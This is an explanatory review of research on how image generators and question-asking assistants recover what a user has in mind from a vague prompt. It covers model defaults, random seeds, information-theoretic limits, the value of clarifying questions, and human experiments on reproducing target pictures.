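# How well AI systems recover what a user has in mind from a partial description

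## What it means to recover a target from a partial description

Image generators, search engines and AI assistants all work from descriptions. A person has something in mind, puts part of it into words, and gets back a picture, a list of results or a piece of code that may not match what they had in mind. How closely it matches depends on both the system and the description.

Suppose a user wants a picture of white cheese, olives, cucumber and a boiled egg on a chipped blue plate by a window, seen from above, but her prompt (the text she gives the model to say what she wants) is only "a breakfast plate". That prompt comes from *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), which notes that people from different cultures would picture very different meals on reading it. In the paper's scheme, a prompt can leave out entities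 (is there a fork?), attributes of those entities (the cuisine, the colour of the plate), relations between them (is the fork on the plate or beside it?) and background matters such as style, location and time of day. A picture has to show some food on some plate in some light, so the generator fills in whatever the prompt leaves out.

### What the generator fills in

When a prompt leaves out details, a model fills in many of them from its training. In *GRADE*, Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024) gave 12 image models prompts that named a thing without describing it, such as a cookie in some setting, and collected 720,000 pictures. A second model answered questions about each picture ("What is the shape of the cookie?"). They then scored the variety of the answers from 0, where all are the same, to 1, where all possible values are equally common. No model averaged above the 0.64 of Stable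 Diffusion 1.4, and the stronger models scored lower, with the later FLUX.1-dev at 0.47. In one case, 98% of the cookies were round. They attribute part of this uniformity to captions in the training data. If pictures of round cookies are captioned only "cookie", a model learns to draw a round cookie when the prompt doesn't specify a shape.

Those models are now old, but Kwon, Lee and Choi (2026) report in *Breaking the Lock-in* that recent models, though they follow prompts well, still often return overly similar pictures for the same prompt.

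Naming a detail does not always override a model's default. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with social stereotypes by writing each scene with an attribute left open, with the stereotypical value, and with the opposite value. In the scenes where Qwen-Image always drew the stereotype when the attribute was left open, it followed 97% of explicit requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for the opposite. It drew a man in every sample for the prompt "a woman mover helping with relocation". The researchers had picked scenes where a default existed, so these figures do not describe prompts in general. They do show that a model can miss the target because the user left out a detail or because the model failed to follow one she gave.

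The rest is chance, because most image generators start from random noise and remove it step by step. A number called the random seed fixes the starting noise. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) reports on about 46 million images made with 1,024 seeds by two models of the time, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and SDXL Turbo. A classifier could identify the seed from the picture alone with over 99.9% accuracy. The position, size and depth of the main object depended largely on the seed and barely changed when the researchers changed an adjective in the prompt. Some seeds tended to produce grey pictures or pictures with borders. So our user may get her plate in the left corner without anyone having chosen to put it there. She can try another seed, but that may change less than it used to, because runs from different seeds converge early in the newer models that Kwon and colleagues examined.

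The unrequested details also seem to take shape in a rough order. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about a finished picture from the generator's internal activity partway through generation. For the prompt "capital letter a", one question concerns the letter's colour, which turned out dark green although the prompt didn't mention colour. Layout, lighting and viewpoint were already fairly readable at step 6 of 28, while textures, clothing and colours became much easier to read later.

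### Underspecified and ambiguous requests

A target is the particular output or item that the system is trying to produce or identify. It could be the breakfast a user has in mind, a film whose title someone has forgotten, a face, or a program that behaves in a certain way.

A request is underspecified when it leaves out details that the right result depends on, as "a breakfast plate" does. It is ambiguous when its words have two or more distinct meanings, as in "a crane by the river", where the crane could be a bird or a machine. Hahn and colleagues make the same distinction. It matters in practice because one question is enough to establish which crane the user means, while there is always more to ask about the breakfast.

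In one sense every request is underspecified. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) compares a complete prompt to the map in Borges's story that grew as large as the empire it depicted, because a prompt that fixed every shadow and texture might have to grow to the scale of the pixels. Nobody needs that much detail, and whether a detail counts as missing depends on what the picture is for. The paper's example is a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the wood of the table probably matters more than the food. The user's mental picture may also have gaps, and any detail will do there.

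### Recall and recognition

To describe a target, a person has to recall its details and put them into words. Someone who does this poorly can still be good at recognition, which means judging whether an attempt on the screen is the same target or resembles it.

The reason is mostly that describing a picture takes different work from judging one. To describe her breakfast, the user has to think of the olives unprompted, find a word for that particular blue, and realise that the camera angle is worth mentioning. When she looks at a picture on the screen, she can see that the angle is wrong, even if she would never have thought to type "from above". Some things also have no good words. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) note in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* that users' goals are often hard to articulate, and they included abstract tile patterns in their experiments as an especially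 difficult case.

Ordinary conversation shows the same gap between recall and recognition. In one recorded exchange, a speaker who could not recall a woman's name described her as "the tall redhead that lives across the street from Larry." The listener said "Oh Gina!" and the speaker recognized the name and confirmed it at once.

Users can recognize only what the system shows them, and an appealing near miss might replace their vague idea of the target. This second risk is far more serious when the target is a stranger's face.

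### The feedback loop

Since first descriptions are thin, most recovery happens over several rounds:

1. The user describes the target, or as much of it as she recalls and thinks worth typing.
2. The system makes an attempt and fills the gaps from training and chance.
3. She compares the attempt with what she has in mind.
4. She sends back some correction, and the system tries again.
5. She stops, because the picture is right, because it is good enough, or because she has had enough.

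*The Image Reconstruction Game* (Hakimov, D'Agostini and colleagues, 2026) builds this loop of description and correction out of two models. A describer model looks at a target picture and writes a description of at most 200 tokens (word fragments). An image generator that never sees the target draws from the description. The describer is then shown the drawing alongside the target and writes a correction, and the two continue until the describer outputs the word DONE or reaches ten turns. The generator's random seed can change between turns, so a drawing may improve because of the correction or by chance. The same is true when a person writes the corrections, and a new attempt can fix one object, such as a plate, while losing another, such as a window.

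The user can make the correction in step 4 in three ways. She can rewrite her text, which requires her to recall what she wants each time. She can pick the closest of several variants the system shows her, which relies mostly on recognition. Or she can answer questions, which falls somewhere between the two. The system asks about an open detail, such as "Which type of cuisine should be pictured?" (an example from Hahn and colleagues), and the user supplies the value, often from a short list. She no longer has to think of the detail herself, but she does have to know the answer.

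### How two people do it

Psychologists have a standard way to study how people recover a target from each other's descriptions. In *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986), two students sat on either side of an opaque screen, each with the same 12 cards showing tangram figures, which are black silhouettes made from seven simple shapes. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order. The other, the matcher, had to put her cards in the same order, and the two could talk as much as they liked. They did this six times with the same figures, reshuffled each time. Eight pairs took part, for about 25 minutes each, and matchers misplaced only 2% of the figures.

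The figures have no names, so the first round was slow. One director introduced a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the fourth round the director called it "the ice skater", and kept that name afterward. On average directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, with the steepest drop between the first and second. The number of turns a director took per figure fell from 3.7 to about one.

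Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs found that elimination alone did not explain why people got quicker, although the last card of a round hardly needs a description. Elimination alone would have shortened descriptions at the same rate in every round. Instead, they shortened by 4.6 words with each position in the first round but by only 0.4 words in the sixth, when the pairs had already agreed on what to call things.

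The partners had built up common ground, the knowledge and beliefs that both hold and take each other to hold. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, call the process of keeping it up to date grounding. A director offers a phrase, and the matcher accepts it, asks for more, or proposes something else. One director was struggling to describe a figure that seemed to be carrying something, or perhaps wearing a hat upside down. The matcher asked whether it was the guy pointing to the left. "Yeah, pointing to the left, that's it!" said the director, who used that phrase in the next round. He had been looking at the figure all along but recognised the right description only when the matcher produced it. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also cite an older finding that speakers shortened their descriptions over time only if their listeners could reply.

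This also makes a prompt like "a breakfast plate" seem more reasonable. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that speakers try to minimise the total effort for both partners, so they often start with a phrase they know is inadequate. They may lack time to plan a better one, or have no way of knowing what the listener will accept. This habit is sensible with a partner who will ask "which one?", but it works less well with a generator that fills the gaps without asking.

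The comparison with image generation is loose because the matcher only had to pick one of 12 cards, not make anything, and the director could see the target throughout. The experiment therefore tests description and agreement but not memory. It is also doubtful whether today's models build common ground at all. *TRACE* (2026) cites work by Zeng and colleagues in which vision-language models systematically failed to shorten their references over repeated turns. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) describes model agents that succeed at such games but, unlike the ice skater pair, don't settle on shared names with a particular partner.

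### How a study can know what someone wanted

Recovery is hard to measure because the target is in the user's head. If she ends up with something other than her original target, an observer cannot tell whether the system failed her or she changed her mind. Researchers have found four ways around this problem, and each involves a trade-off.

Researchers can show people a target and ask them to get a model to reproduce it. Vafa and colleagues sample the target picture from the same model their participants will use, so the model is certainly able to draw it. Everyone knows what counts as success, but the participants did not want the picture before they saw it, and they hardly need to recall anything while it is in front of them.

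Researchers can also give the target to a simulated user, a language model that plays the person. Hahn and colleagues gave theirs a picture and had it answer an agent's questions about the picture. M R and colleagues started from very detailed descriptions, deleted some of the details, and counted how many an assistant recovered by asking questions. This method is cheap, and it is exact because the researchers know which details are missing. But a model with the complete description may not behave like a real person, because it never forgets and can always give an answer that is in the text. M R and colleagues therefore also tested their assistant with 76 people, who had reference images to match.

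A third way is to rely on someone's memory of a real thing, such as a film she saw years ago or a face she saw last week. This puts real demands on her recall, and the system's answer can be checked against the real thing. But her memory may be wrong, in which case a system could match it perfectly and still give the wrong answer.

Finally, researchers can ask people whether they are satisfied. This is the only method that works when people come with their own goals, but it cannot distinguish a user who got what she had in mind from one who got something else and liked it. Some satisfaction ratings also come from people other than the user. Vafa and colleagues asked outside raters how satisfied they would be if they had been aiming for the target picture and had got the generated one instead.

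### Similarity scores

A study that has a target picture still needs a similarity score, which measures how close an attempt came to the target. People can provide the score, typically by rating a pair of pictures from 0 to 10, or a neural network can compute it.

The networks mostly work by turning each picture into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and comparing the lists. If each list is thought of as an arrow, two arrows pointing the same way have a cosine similarity of 1, and the value falls as they point further apart. What the score measures depends on how the network was trained. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pictures with text from the internet, by having it predict which caption belonged to which picture, so it is good at recognizing the things captions mention. Two pictures that would both carry the caption "breakfast on a plate" will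 tend to have similar embeddings, even if they differ in a detail the user cares about, such as the olives.

DreamSim aims to measure the similarity of pictures more as people see it. According to *DreamSim* (2023), earlier measures compared pixels and small patches, and missed differences in layout, pose and content. The researchers showed people a reference picture with two variants and asked which variant was closer. They then adjusted existing networks to agree with the answers, using about 20,000 of these triplets. The DreamSim distance between two pictures is one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, so 0 means the network measures no difference.

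None of these measures can replace the user's own judgement. Rassin and colleagues note that common feature-based measures would rate two pictures of a bottle as very similar if only the bottle's colour differed, yet colour may be the only thing the user cared about. Hakimov and colleagues left CLIP out of their evaluation because it diverges from human judgement. Even their best automated judge reached only slight-to-fair agreement with people on which of two drawings was closer to the target.

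Human raters have a related difficulty, because pictures can be alike in some respects and different in others. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two sets of four pictures was more varied. People answered correctly 30% of the time when they weren't told which attribute to judge, and 82.5% of the time when they were. The study tested judgements of variety, but raters face much the same problem when they have to say how similar two pictures of breakfast are without knowing whether the food or the table matters.

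## How much words, choices and answers can convey

The prompt "a breakfast plate" rules out almost every possible picture but still leaves too many to tell which one the user has in mind. Suppose N pictures fit the prompt, and each is equally likely to be the right one. Information theory measures the missing information in bits. Choosing between two pictures takes one bit, and each doubling of the number of pictures adds another, so N pictures leave log₂ N bits missing.

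### Counting what is missing

Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, applied this count to a guessing game about the world's 40 most populous cities. One model asks yes-or-no questions, a second knows the city and answers, and a third removes the cities that no longer fit. Identifying one of the 40 cities takes log₂ 40, or 5.32, bits. A question's information gain is the drop in the number of bits still needed. A first answer that leaves 20 cities gains one bit, and one that leaves 10 gains two.

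A yes-or-no question yields at most one bit on average, and it yields that much only if yes and no are equally likely. Ten answers can therefore separate at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, candidates. Most questions yield less. If the answer is yes for one city in ten, a yes leaves 4 of the 40 cities and yields 3.32 bits, but nine times out of ten the answer is no, which leaves 36 cities and yields 0.15 bits. The average is about 0.47 bits. "Are there olives on the plate?" is probably a question of this kind.

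A choice among four pictures conveys at most 2 bits, and only if each picture was equally likely to be the closest to what the user has in mind. If three of them are obviously wrong, the system learns almost nothing from the user's choice. It also learns nothing directly about features all four share, such as a camera angle. In the picture-choosing method that Vafa and colleagues tested, the user keeps her current picture or takes one of two new ones, which conveys at most 1.58 bits per round.

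Open questions can gain much more information than yes-or-no questions. In Battleship, a player has to locate ships hidden on a grid, and *Loose LIPS Sink Ships* (2024) gives the example "What is the top-left corner of the red ship?" If 32 squares are equally likely, the answer conveys 5 bits. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, allowed only yes-or-no answers in their version of the game, because players could otherwise have asked for the coordinates of all the ships. An assistant that draws pictures can ask such open questions freely. "Please describe the whole picture" may be the most informative one, but the user then has to do all the work of recall.

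### How much a prompt carries

A prompt can carry far more information than ten yes-or-no answers. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports an estimate for English equivalent to about 3.7 bits per token. At three or four characters per token, that agrees with the estimate of roughly one bit per character by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. At that rate, the 17 characters of "A breakfast plate" carry perhaps 17 bits. The median first prompt in the user study by M R and colleagues had 74 words and would carry around 400 bits.

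These figures are rough. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek found in *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) that text becomes steadily more predictable as the preceding text gets longer, up to about 10,000 characters, so a short prompt should carry more bits per character than a long one. More importantly, the figures count all the bits in the text, and only some of those concern the target. "A plate of breakfast" and "a breakfast plate" differ by several bits but probably describe the same picture. The count is therefore an upper limit on what the prompt could convey about the target.

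Bhown, Mukherjee and colleagues (2018), in *Towards improved lossy image compression*, measured how much text people use to try to convey a full picture. One person saw a photograph or sketch and sent instructions by text chat to another, who tried to rebuild it with image-editing tools and public pictures from the internet. The describer could watch the reconstruction in progress. The compressed chats for 13 pictures ranged from 0.9 to 6.6 kilobytes, or roughly 7,000 to 53,000 bits. Outside raters scored the results on a scale of 1 to 10.

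A longer chat did not guarantee a better result. A sketch of a wolf had the shortest chat and the highest score, 8.25, while a rock wall had the longest chat and scored 4.41. A face scored lowest, at 2.95. The researchers suspect that raters cared more about seeing the right face than the right wolf. The chats could also include web links, so a link of a few dozen characters might supply a whole photograph of the Eiffel Tower. Message size also doesn't count the information the receiver already has, which is extensive for a generator trained on millions of captioned pictures.

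Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, proved what follows when too little gets through. Take K equally likely tasks that differ enough that any single response meant to serve two of them has an average loss of at least δ. If at most B bits about the task reach the model, the expected loss is at least

δ × (1 − (B + 1) / log₂ K)

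whenever that number is positive. With 1,024 tasks and 4 bits, the loss is at least δ × (1 − 5/10), or half of δ. A better model would not help, because different tasks arrive looking the same.

Their example is a patient who rates pain on a ten-point scale. If severity runs continuously from 0 to 1, patients at 0.61 and 0.69 both say "seven". The best guess for both is 0.65, and more training can't make it exact. But the guess is never off by more than 0.05, which may not matter. The theorem proves that some error is unavoidable, but its size depends on the case. Follow-up questions can still help, since each useful answer raises B.

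### What one wrong answer does

Suppose a picture has ten open details with two possible values each, which makes 1,024 candidates. The assistant asks about each detail once and rules out every candidate that contradicts an answer. If the user gets one answer wrong, the assistant rules out the picture she has in mind, and no later answer can restore it. The assistant still ends with exactly one candidate and can't tell from the answers that it is wrong.

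Such mistakes are common enough to matter. In the Battleship game, the human players who answered questions could see the whole board, but Grand and colleagues found that only 92.5% of their answers were correct. If errors at that rate are independent, all ten answers will be right only 46% of the time. Someone answering from memory might do worse.

Grand and colleagues reweight the candidates rather than eliminate those that contradict an answer. With an error rate of 7.5%, the assistant multiplies the probability of each candidate that fits an answer by 0.925 and that of each candidate that doesn't by 0.075, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. After the ten questions about the picture, the candidate that fits every answer has a probability of 46%, and the ten candidates that contradict a single answer have 3.7% each. The favourite is the same as before, but the probabilities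 now show that it is more likely wrong than right and which alternatives to check.

Errors also reduce what each answer conveys. Write H(x) for the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability x. If the true answer is yes with probability p and the error rate is ε, the expected gain is

H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε)

or the uncertainty about the answer minus the part of it that comes from errors. For an evenly split question with an error rate of 7.5%, this is 1 − 0.38, or 0.62 bits. Ten such answers give at most 6.2 bits where ten reliable ones would give 10.

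A few extra questions can buy back much of the loss. Mathematicians have studied this as Ulam's game, in which one player thinks of a number and may lie once. Osthus and Watkinson (2007), in *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie*, give a short proof for many cases of a result by Andrzej Pelc. For an even number n of candidates, the questioner needs the smallest q for which

n ≤ 2^q / (q + 1)

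The q + 1 counts the patterns of answers possible for each candidate, since the answers may all be true or any one of the q may be a lie. For 1,024 candidates, q is 14. For a million, it is 25, compared with 20 if every answer is true. In Osthus and Watkinson's strategy for 1,024 candidates, the questioner first asks the ten questions that would be enough without lies, then uses four more to choose among the 11 candidates that fit all the answers or all but one.

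If our user answers 14 questions with 92.5% accuracy, she has a 72% chance of making at most one error. Four extra questions would therefore raise the chance of reaching her picture from 46% to 72%.

### What an answer is worth

So far every bit has counted the same, although the food and the wood of the table in the family breakfast may matter to very different degrees. M R and colleagues therefore judge a question by its value of information, the improvement in the result that the assistant can expect from learning the answer:

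V(a | h) = E[ max over y of E[U(y) | h, a, o] ] − max over y of E[U(y) | h]

Here h is the conversation so far, a is a question, o is the user's answer, y is an output such as a picture, and U(y) is how good that output is for the user. E is an expected value, an average weighted by probability. The part before the minus sign is the best expected result once the assistant has the answer, averaged over the answers the user might give. The part after it is the best expected result if the assistant draws now.

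Suppose a perfect breakfast picture is worth 10 points to the user. The food could be eggs or pancakes and the table could be oak or pine, all equally likely, so learning either detail conveys exactly one bit. The wrong food loses 6 points and the wrong wood loses 1. If the assistant draws without asking, it gets each detail wrong half the time and can expect 10 − 3 − 0.5, or 6.5 points. Knowing the food would raise that to 9.5, a gain of 3, while knowing the wood would raise it only to 7, a gain of 0.5. If each question takes up 1 point's worth of the user's time and patience, the assistant should ask about the food and guess the wood. For a furniture catalogue the two penalties might be reversed, and then it should ask only about the wood.

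*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a rule for when to stop asking questions. Before each turn, the assistant estimates the value of every candidate question and subtracts a fixed penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if none has a positive net value. An equally uncertain assistant may therefore ask more questions when a correct answer is worth more. In the experiments, a correct guess of an animal earned 1 and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10, and the penalty in one comparison was 0.05 per question. With that penalty, a question that raises the chance of being right by three percentage points is not worth asking for the animal, where it adds 0.03, but is worth asking for the diagnosis, where it adds 0.3.

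The rule considers one question at a time, so the assistant may stop asking too early. Suppose a picture scores 6 if both food and wood are right and 0 otherwise, and each question subtracts 2 points. Without asking anything, the assistant has a one in four chance of getting both right, for an expected score of 1.5. One answer raises that to 3, a gain of 1.5, which is less than the 2 points subtracted, so the assistant asks neither question. Both answers together would raise it to 6, a gain of 4.5 for 4 points subtracted. M R and colleagues note that a question of little immediate value can make later ones useful. Grand and colleagues also plan only one step ahead, because planning over longer sequences is computationally very hard.

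### Producibility and steerability

Even with every answer in hand, the user may not get her picture, because the model might be unable to draw it. Vafa and colleagues separate this from the difficulty of getting the model to draw something it can. Producibility is how good and how varied a model's possible outputs are. Steerability is how close users can bring the model to the best output it is able to make for their goal. If a reward measures how well an output serves that goal, then

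ideal − reached = (ideal − best the model can make) + (best the model can make − reached)

The first bracket is the producibility gap and the second is the steerability gap. Suppose the ideal picture would score 10, the best one the model can make would score 9, and the one the user ends up with scores 5. The producibility gap is then 1 and the steerability gap is 4. A model with a wider range could raise the user's score by at most 1 without better steering, while a better way of directing the present model could raise it by up to 4.

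A model can have a small steerability gap because it produces a limited range of pictures. A model that always produced the same picture would have no gap, because nobody could do better or worse with it. Vafa and colleagues demonstrated a milder version of this by restricting Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo to fewer random seeds. People got closer to their targets, but the model became less able to match pictures made by other models.

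When a goal exists only in the user's head, neither the producibility gap nor the steerability gap can be measured, because nobody knows the best picture the model could have made for her. Vafa and colleagues avoid this problem by sampling the target from the model itself. They define the reward as minus the distance between an attempt and the target, as other people judge it. The target is at distance 0 from itself, so the ideal reward is 0. The model has already produced the target, so it can earn that reward, and the producibility gap is 0. If a participant's attempt is at distance 4, the steerability gap is 4.

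The pictures people want may be quite different from pictures sampled this way, so a model could do well on such targets and still be unable to draw what most of its users want.

### When the assumptions fail

These calculations all require a fixed target. If the user sees an attempt and decides she would prefer pancakes after all, a strict process of elimination has already ruled them out. A measured loss of 5 may also be misleading, because she might rate the same picture 9 by her new standard. The formula for the value of information has a similar problem. It treats U as something a question reveals, but she may not have thought about the table until she is asked about it. M R and colleagues acknowledge that their participants could look at a fixed picture throughout, while people who delegate work may have uncertain or changing preferences.

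A user may have a fixed target but be satisfied by any of several results, in which case counting every possibility overstates how much information is missing. If any of 64 pictures among the 1,024 would please her, and the assistant can ask about what those 64 have in common, four answers may be enough, rather than the ten needed to identify a single picture. The theorem by Mguni and colleagues does not apply here either, because it requires that no single response serve two tasks well.

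Unreliable answers reduce the value of a question less than they hinder elimination. In the breakfast example, following an answer with error rate ε leaves an expected loss of 6ε on the food, so the answer is worth 3 − 6ε, or 2.55 at an error rate of 7.5%. Asking carries a loss of 1, so it is worthwhile unless the user is wrong at least a third of the time. If she picks at random, the answer is worth nothing.

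Repeated errors are harder to deal with. If she misremembers the colour of a plate, she will probably give the same wrong answer every time, and asking again will only make the assistant more confident in it. The reweighting formula assumes that errors are independent, so it does not correct for this.

If the assistant misjudges what matters, asking can be worse than not asking. Suppose the picture is for the furniture catalogue, so the wrong wood means a loss of 6 and the wrong food a loss of 1, but the assistant has these reversed. Asking about the food adds 1 to the user's loss, and guessing the wood adds an expected 3, for a total of 4. Her expected loss would have been 3.5 if the assistant had drawn at once and 1.5 if it had asked about the wood. The mistake doesn't change the bit counts, because they don't include losses.

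In practice, neither the loss from a missing detail nor the burden of a question is well known. M R and colleagues say that an assistant rarely knows beforehand which missing detail will cause the greatest loss and has to predict it. They weighted every missing detail equally when training their assistant, although their formula allows different weights. Scores with and without importance weights correlated at 0.985 or above, so the choice made little difference on their data, but the weights came from a language model, not users. Dong and colleagues give every question the same penalty and call this a simplification. A tenth question is probably more annoying than a first, and a free description takes more effort than a yes or a no.

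The assistant also needs a sensible prior, meaning its beliefs about what people want before it asks them anything. Suppose half of all users want eggs, but the assistant is 90% sure of pancakes. It expects to be wrong one time in ten, with a loss of 6 each time, so it values the food question at only 0.6. It therefore doesn't ask, and users lose 3 on average. Such a belief could come from skewed examples. An assistant that had learned about cookies from the image models' pictures, which showed nearly every cookie as round, would see no reason to ask about the shape.

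Dong and colleagues compared their models' stated probabilities with how often the models were right. The match was reasonable for animals but worse for medical diagnoses. Their rule still equalled or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, so it apparently works without perfect probabilities.

The candidates have to include the target, because reweighting can raise a low probability but not a probability of zero. The game with 40 cities meets this condition because Pedrozo and colleagues chose the target from the list. Nobody has a full list of the breakfasts a person might imagine, so the number of bits missing from "a breakfast plate" is unknown, and an assistant that offers the user four cuisines should probably add "something else" as an option.

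## Experiments in which people try to reproduce a picture they can see

In a reproduction task, the participant types a prompt, sees what the model draws and tries again, with the target picture on the screen throughout. These experiments therefore test whether people can put a visible picture into words and whether the model follows those words. They don't test how well people remember a picture or what happens when their intentions are vague.

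Someone with only a mental picture of her breakfast would probably find the task harder than a participant who can see the picture. But she might be happy with many different blue plates, while the participant has to match a particular one, so a low score in a reproduction task doesn't mean that ordinary users are equally dissatisfied.

### A guessing game

The largest collection of attempts comes from a public online game that ran from March to May 2023. *ArtWhisperer* (Vodrahalli and Zou, 2024) recorded 51,026 prompts from about 2,250 players, who tried to match 191 targets using Stable Diffusion 2.1. Some targets were pictures from Wikipedia and others came from prompts that AI artists had used. After each prompt, the player saw the new picture and a score from 0 to 100, based on the distance between the CLIP embeddings of the new picture and the target.

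The average score rose from 51.9 for the first prompt to 70.3 for the last, but a new prompt scored higher than the previous one only 48.6% of the time. In about 10% of cases the score changed by less than a point, and in the remaining 41% it fell.

These figures are compatible if the gains were larger than the losses. Players also decided when to stop. Someone who has just scored 85 is more likely to quit than someone who has just dropped to 40, so the last prompt will tend to be good even if the player has learned nothing.

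Most players made small edits to their prompts, even when their first ones had done badly. The last prompts for a picture varied about as much between players as the first ones did, although they scored better, so quite different texts can lead to similar pictures.

Vodrahalli and Zou define steerability as the average number of prompts a player needs to score above 80. To estimate it, they sorted scores into five bands, counted how often players moved from one band to another with their next prompt, and used those frequencies to simulate many games. By this measure, players could steer the model more easily towards pictures of cities and nature than towards art and fantasy. The simulation assumes that the next score depends only on the current one, so it ignores anything a player learned earlier in the game.

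The game was also easier than ordinary use because the researchers fixed the random seed. For each target, they tried 50 seeds and kept the one with which the original caption or prompt produced the image closest to the target.

### Ten models and five attempts

Vafa and colleagues gave their participants no such help. They tested ten image models, including DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, four versions of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, and two of Flux. They created each target by having a model draw a random caption from a collection of detailed image descriptions. Participants saw the picture without the caption and had five attempts to get the same model to reproduce it, normally with a different random seed each time. The 277 participants worked on 554 targets and produced 2,770 pictures.

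Other people rated the pictures. They said they would have been dissatisfied with 60% of them if they had been aiming for the target, and very dissatisfied with 27%. They would have been very satisfied with only 10%. These ratings cover all five attempts, so the final pictures may have been rated somewhat higher.

The differences between models were mostly small. Photon-flash did best and DALL-E 2 worst, and larger versions of a model did only slightly better than smaller ones. The ranking is hard to interpret because each model had its own target pictures. DALL-E 2 may have scored low partly because its pictures are harder to describe.

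Raters also compared each participant's fifth picture with their first. They judged the fifth closer to the target 62% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The rate was 74% for Photon-flash but only 51% for Stable Diffusion 3 Large.

Pictures differed from the target partly because participants described it poorly and partly because the model didn't draw what they described. Vafa and colleagues showed judges a participant's prompt, the target, and the picture the model had drawn from that prompt, and asked which of the two pictures the prompt described better. If the model had drawn exactly what the prompt specified, its picture should fit the prompt at least as well as the target does. But judges chose the target for 54% of first prompts and 62% of fifth prompts.

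The figure for first prompts is close to an even split. The higher figure for fifth prompts suggests that the descriptions improved faster than the pictures. If a participant adds "chipped" and the plate still comes out whole, her prompt describes the target better, but the picture is no closer to it.

### How much of the improvement is luck

Scores were higher when the researchers counted each participant's best attempt instead of the last. On average, the best attempt's DreamSim similarity to the target was 23% higher than the first attempt's. But choosing the best of several attempts produces an improvement even when participants learn nothing, because if five pictures differ only by luck, the best of them beats the first in four cases out of five.

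To estimate how much improvement was possible without feedback, Vafa and colleagues used what they call blind steering. They took 100 participants' first prompts and asked GPT-4o, a language model, to write four variations of each that added detail. They showed it neither the target nor any of the pictures. The image model then generated a picture from each variation, and the researchers took the one closest to the target. If none was closer than the participant's first picture, they counted the improvement as zero.

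These blind rewrites produced 52% of the improvement that participants achieved with their own four rewrites. With 20 blind rewrites per prompt, they produced 87%.

About half of the participants' improvement was therefore possible without looking at the target or at any earlier attempt. Vafa and colleagues attribute this half to random chance, which may overstate the role of chance. GPT-4o had to make each description more detailed, and the targets came from detailed captions, so the added detail may have helped. Generating four more images from the unchanged first prompt would show how much of the improvement came from chance alone.

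The result also assumes that someone can pick out the best picture. The researchers used the target to do this for both GPT-4o and the participants. A user with a target in mind would have to choose for herself, but that takes recognition rather than recall.

Vafa and colleagues made Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo easier to steer, but narrowed its range, by limiting its seeds. The normal model has about 4.3 billion seeds, and the restricted versions had one, two or three.

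To estimate the loss of range, the researchers took 50 pictures made by models outside the Stable Diffusion family and looked for the closest match each version could generate, trying up to 30 combinations of seed and reworded prompt. There may have been fewer combinations to try with the one-seed version, so part of its apparent loss could come from the shorter search.

In another survey, participants could choose the seed in the eight models that allowed it. This made no significant difference, with an average DreamSim similarity of 0.674 with the choice and 0.672 without it. Participants could keep the seed of a picture whose style they liked, but they could not know which of the 4.3 billion seeds had produced the target.

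### Ten attempts with the same seed

If changes of seed hide the effect of better prompts, people should improve more visibly when the seed stays the same. In *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Prompts?* (Trinh, Seidenberger and colleagues, 2025), 20 university students each made ten attempts to reproduce each of ten target pictures, each showing an astronaut, a cat, a man, a robot or a woman. Stable Diffusion 3 generated both the targets and the attempts from one fixed seed.

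The students improved over successive attempts. After adjusting for differences among students and among targets, the researchers estimated that the first attempt scored 0.053 lower than the tenth on a combined similarity scale, and the sixth scored 0.023 lower. From the seventh attempt onwards, the difference from the tenth was not statistically significant.

Trinh and colleagues' estimates don't really support their conclusion that progress levelled off around the seventh attempt. The score rose by 0.030 over the five steps from the first attempt to the sixth, and by 0.023 over the four steps from the sixth to the tenth, so the average pace hardly changed. The difference between the seventh and tenth attempts may not have been statistically significant simply because it was small and the experiment had only 20 students.

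The students also ranked their own ten pictures for each target. In the 150 rankings that the researchers analysed, the tenth picture came top 44 times, the ninth 21 times and the first 12 times. If the order of attempts made no difference, each would have come top about 15 times.

This supports the view that people get closer to a target with practice. But the preference for the tenth picture is suspiciously strong, given that the ninth and tenth attempts differed by only 0.001 on the similarity scale. The students may have noticed improvements that the scale didn't measure, or they may have favoured the picture they had just finished. Trinh and colleagues say that the fixed number of attempts may have biased the later ones.

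For half of the targets, students saw a similarity score after each attempt, but the score made no significant difference to their progress. That seems plausible because they could already compare the two pictures by eye. They could learn from a score of 0.6 that something was wrong, but not which words to change.

### Whether similarity scores match human judgement

Trinh and colleagues checked four automatic measures against the students' rankings using an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and near 0 when they are unrelated.

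| Measure | Agreement with students |
|---|---|
| Perceptual similarity (compares features from an image-recognition network) | 0.69 |
| CLIP, smaller version | 0.62 |
| CLIP, larger version | 0.53 |
| ImageHash (compares short codes computed from the pixels) | 0.25 |

The researchers call the first three figures moderate agreement, and they dropped ImageHash from the rest of their analysis. The larger CLIP network is supposed to capture finer detail, but its results matched the students' judgments less closely than the smaller network's did. A different group of five students tested each measure, so some of the difference may come from differences between the groups.

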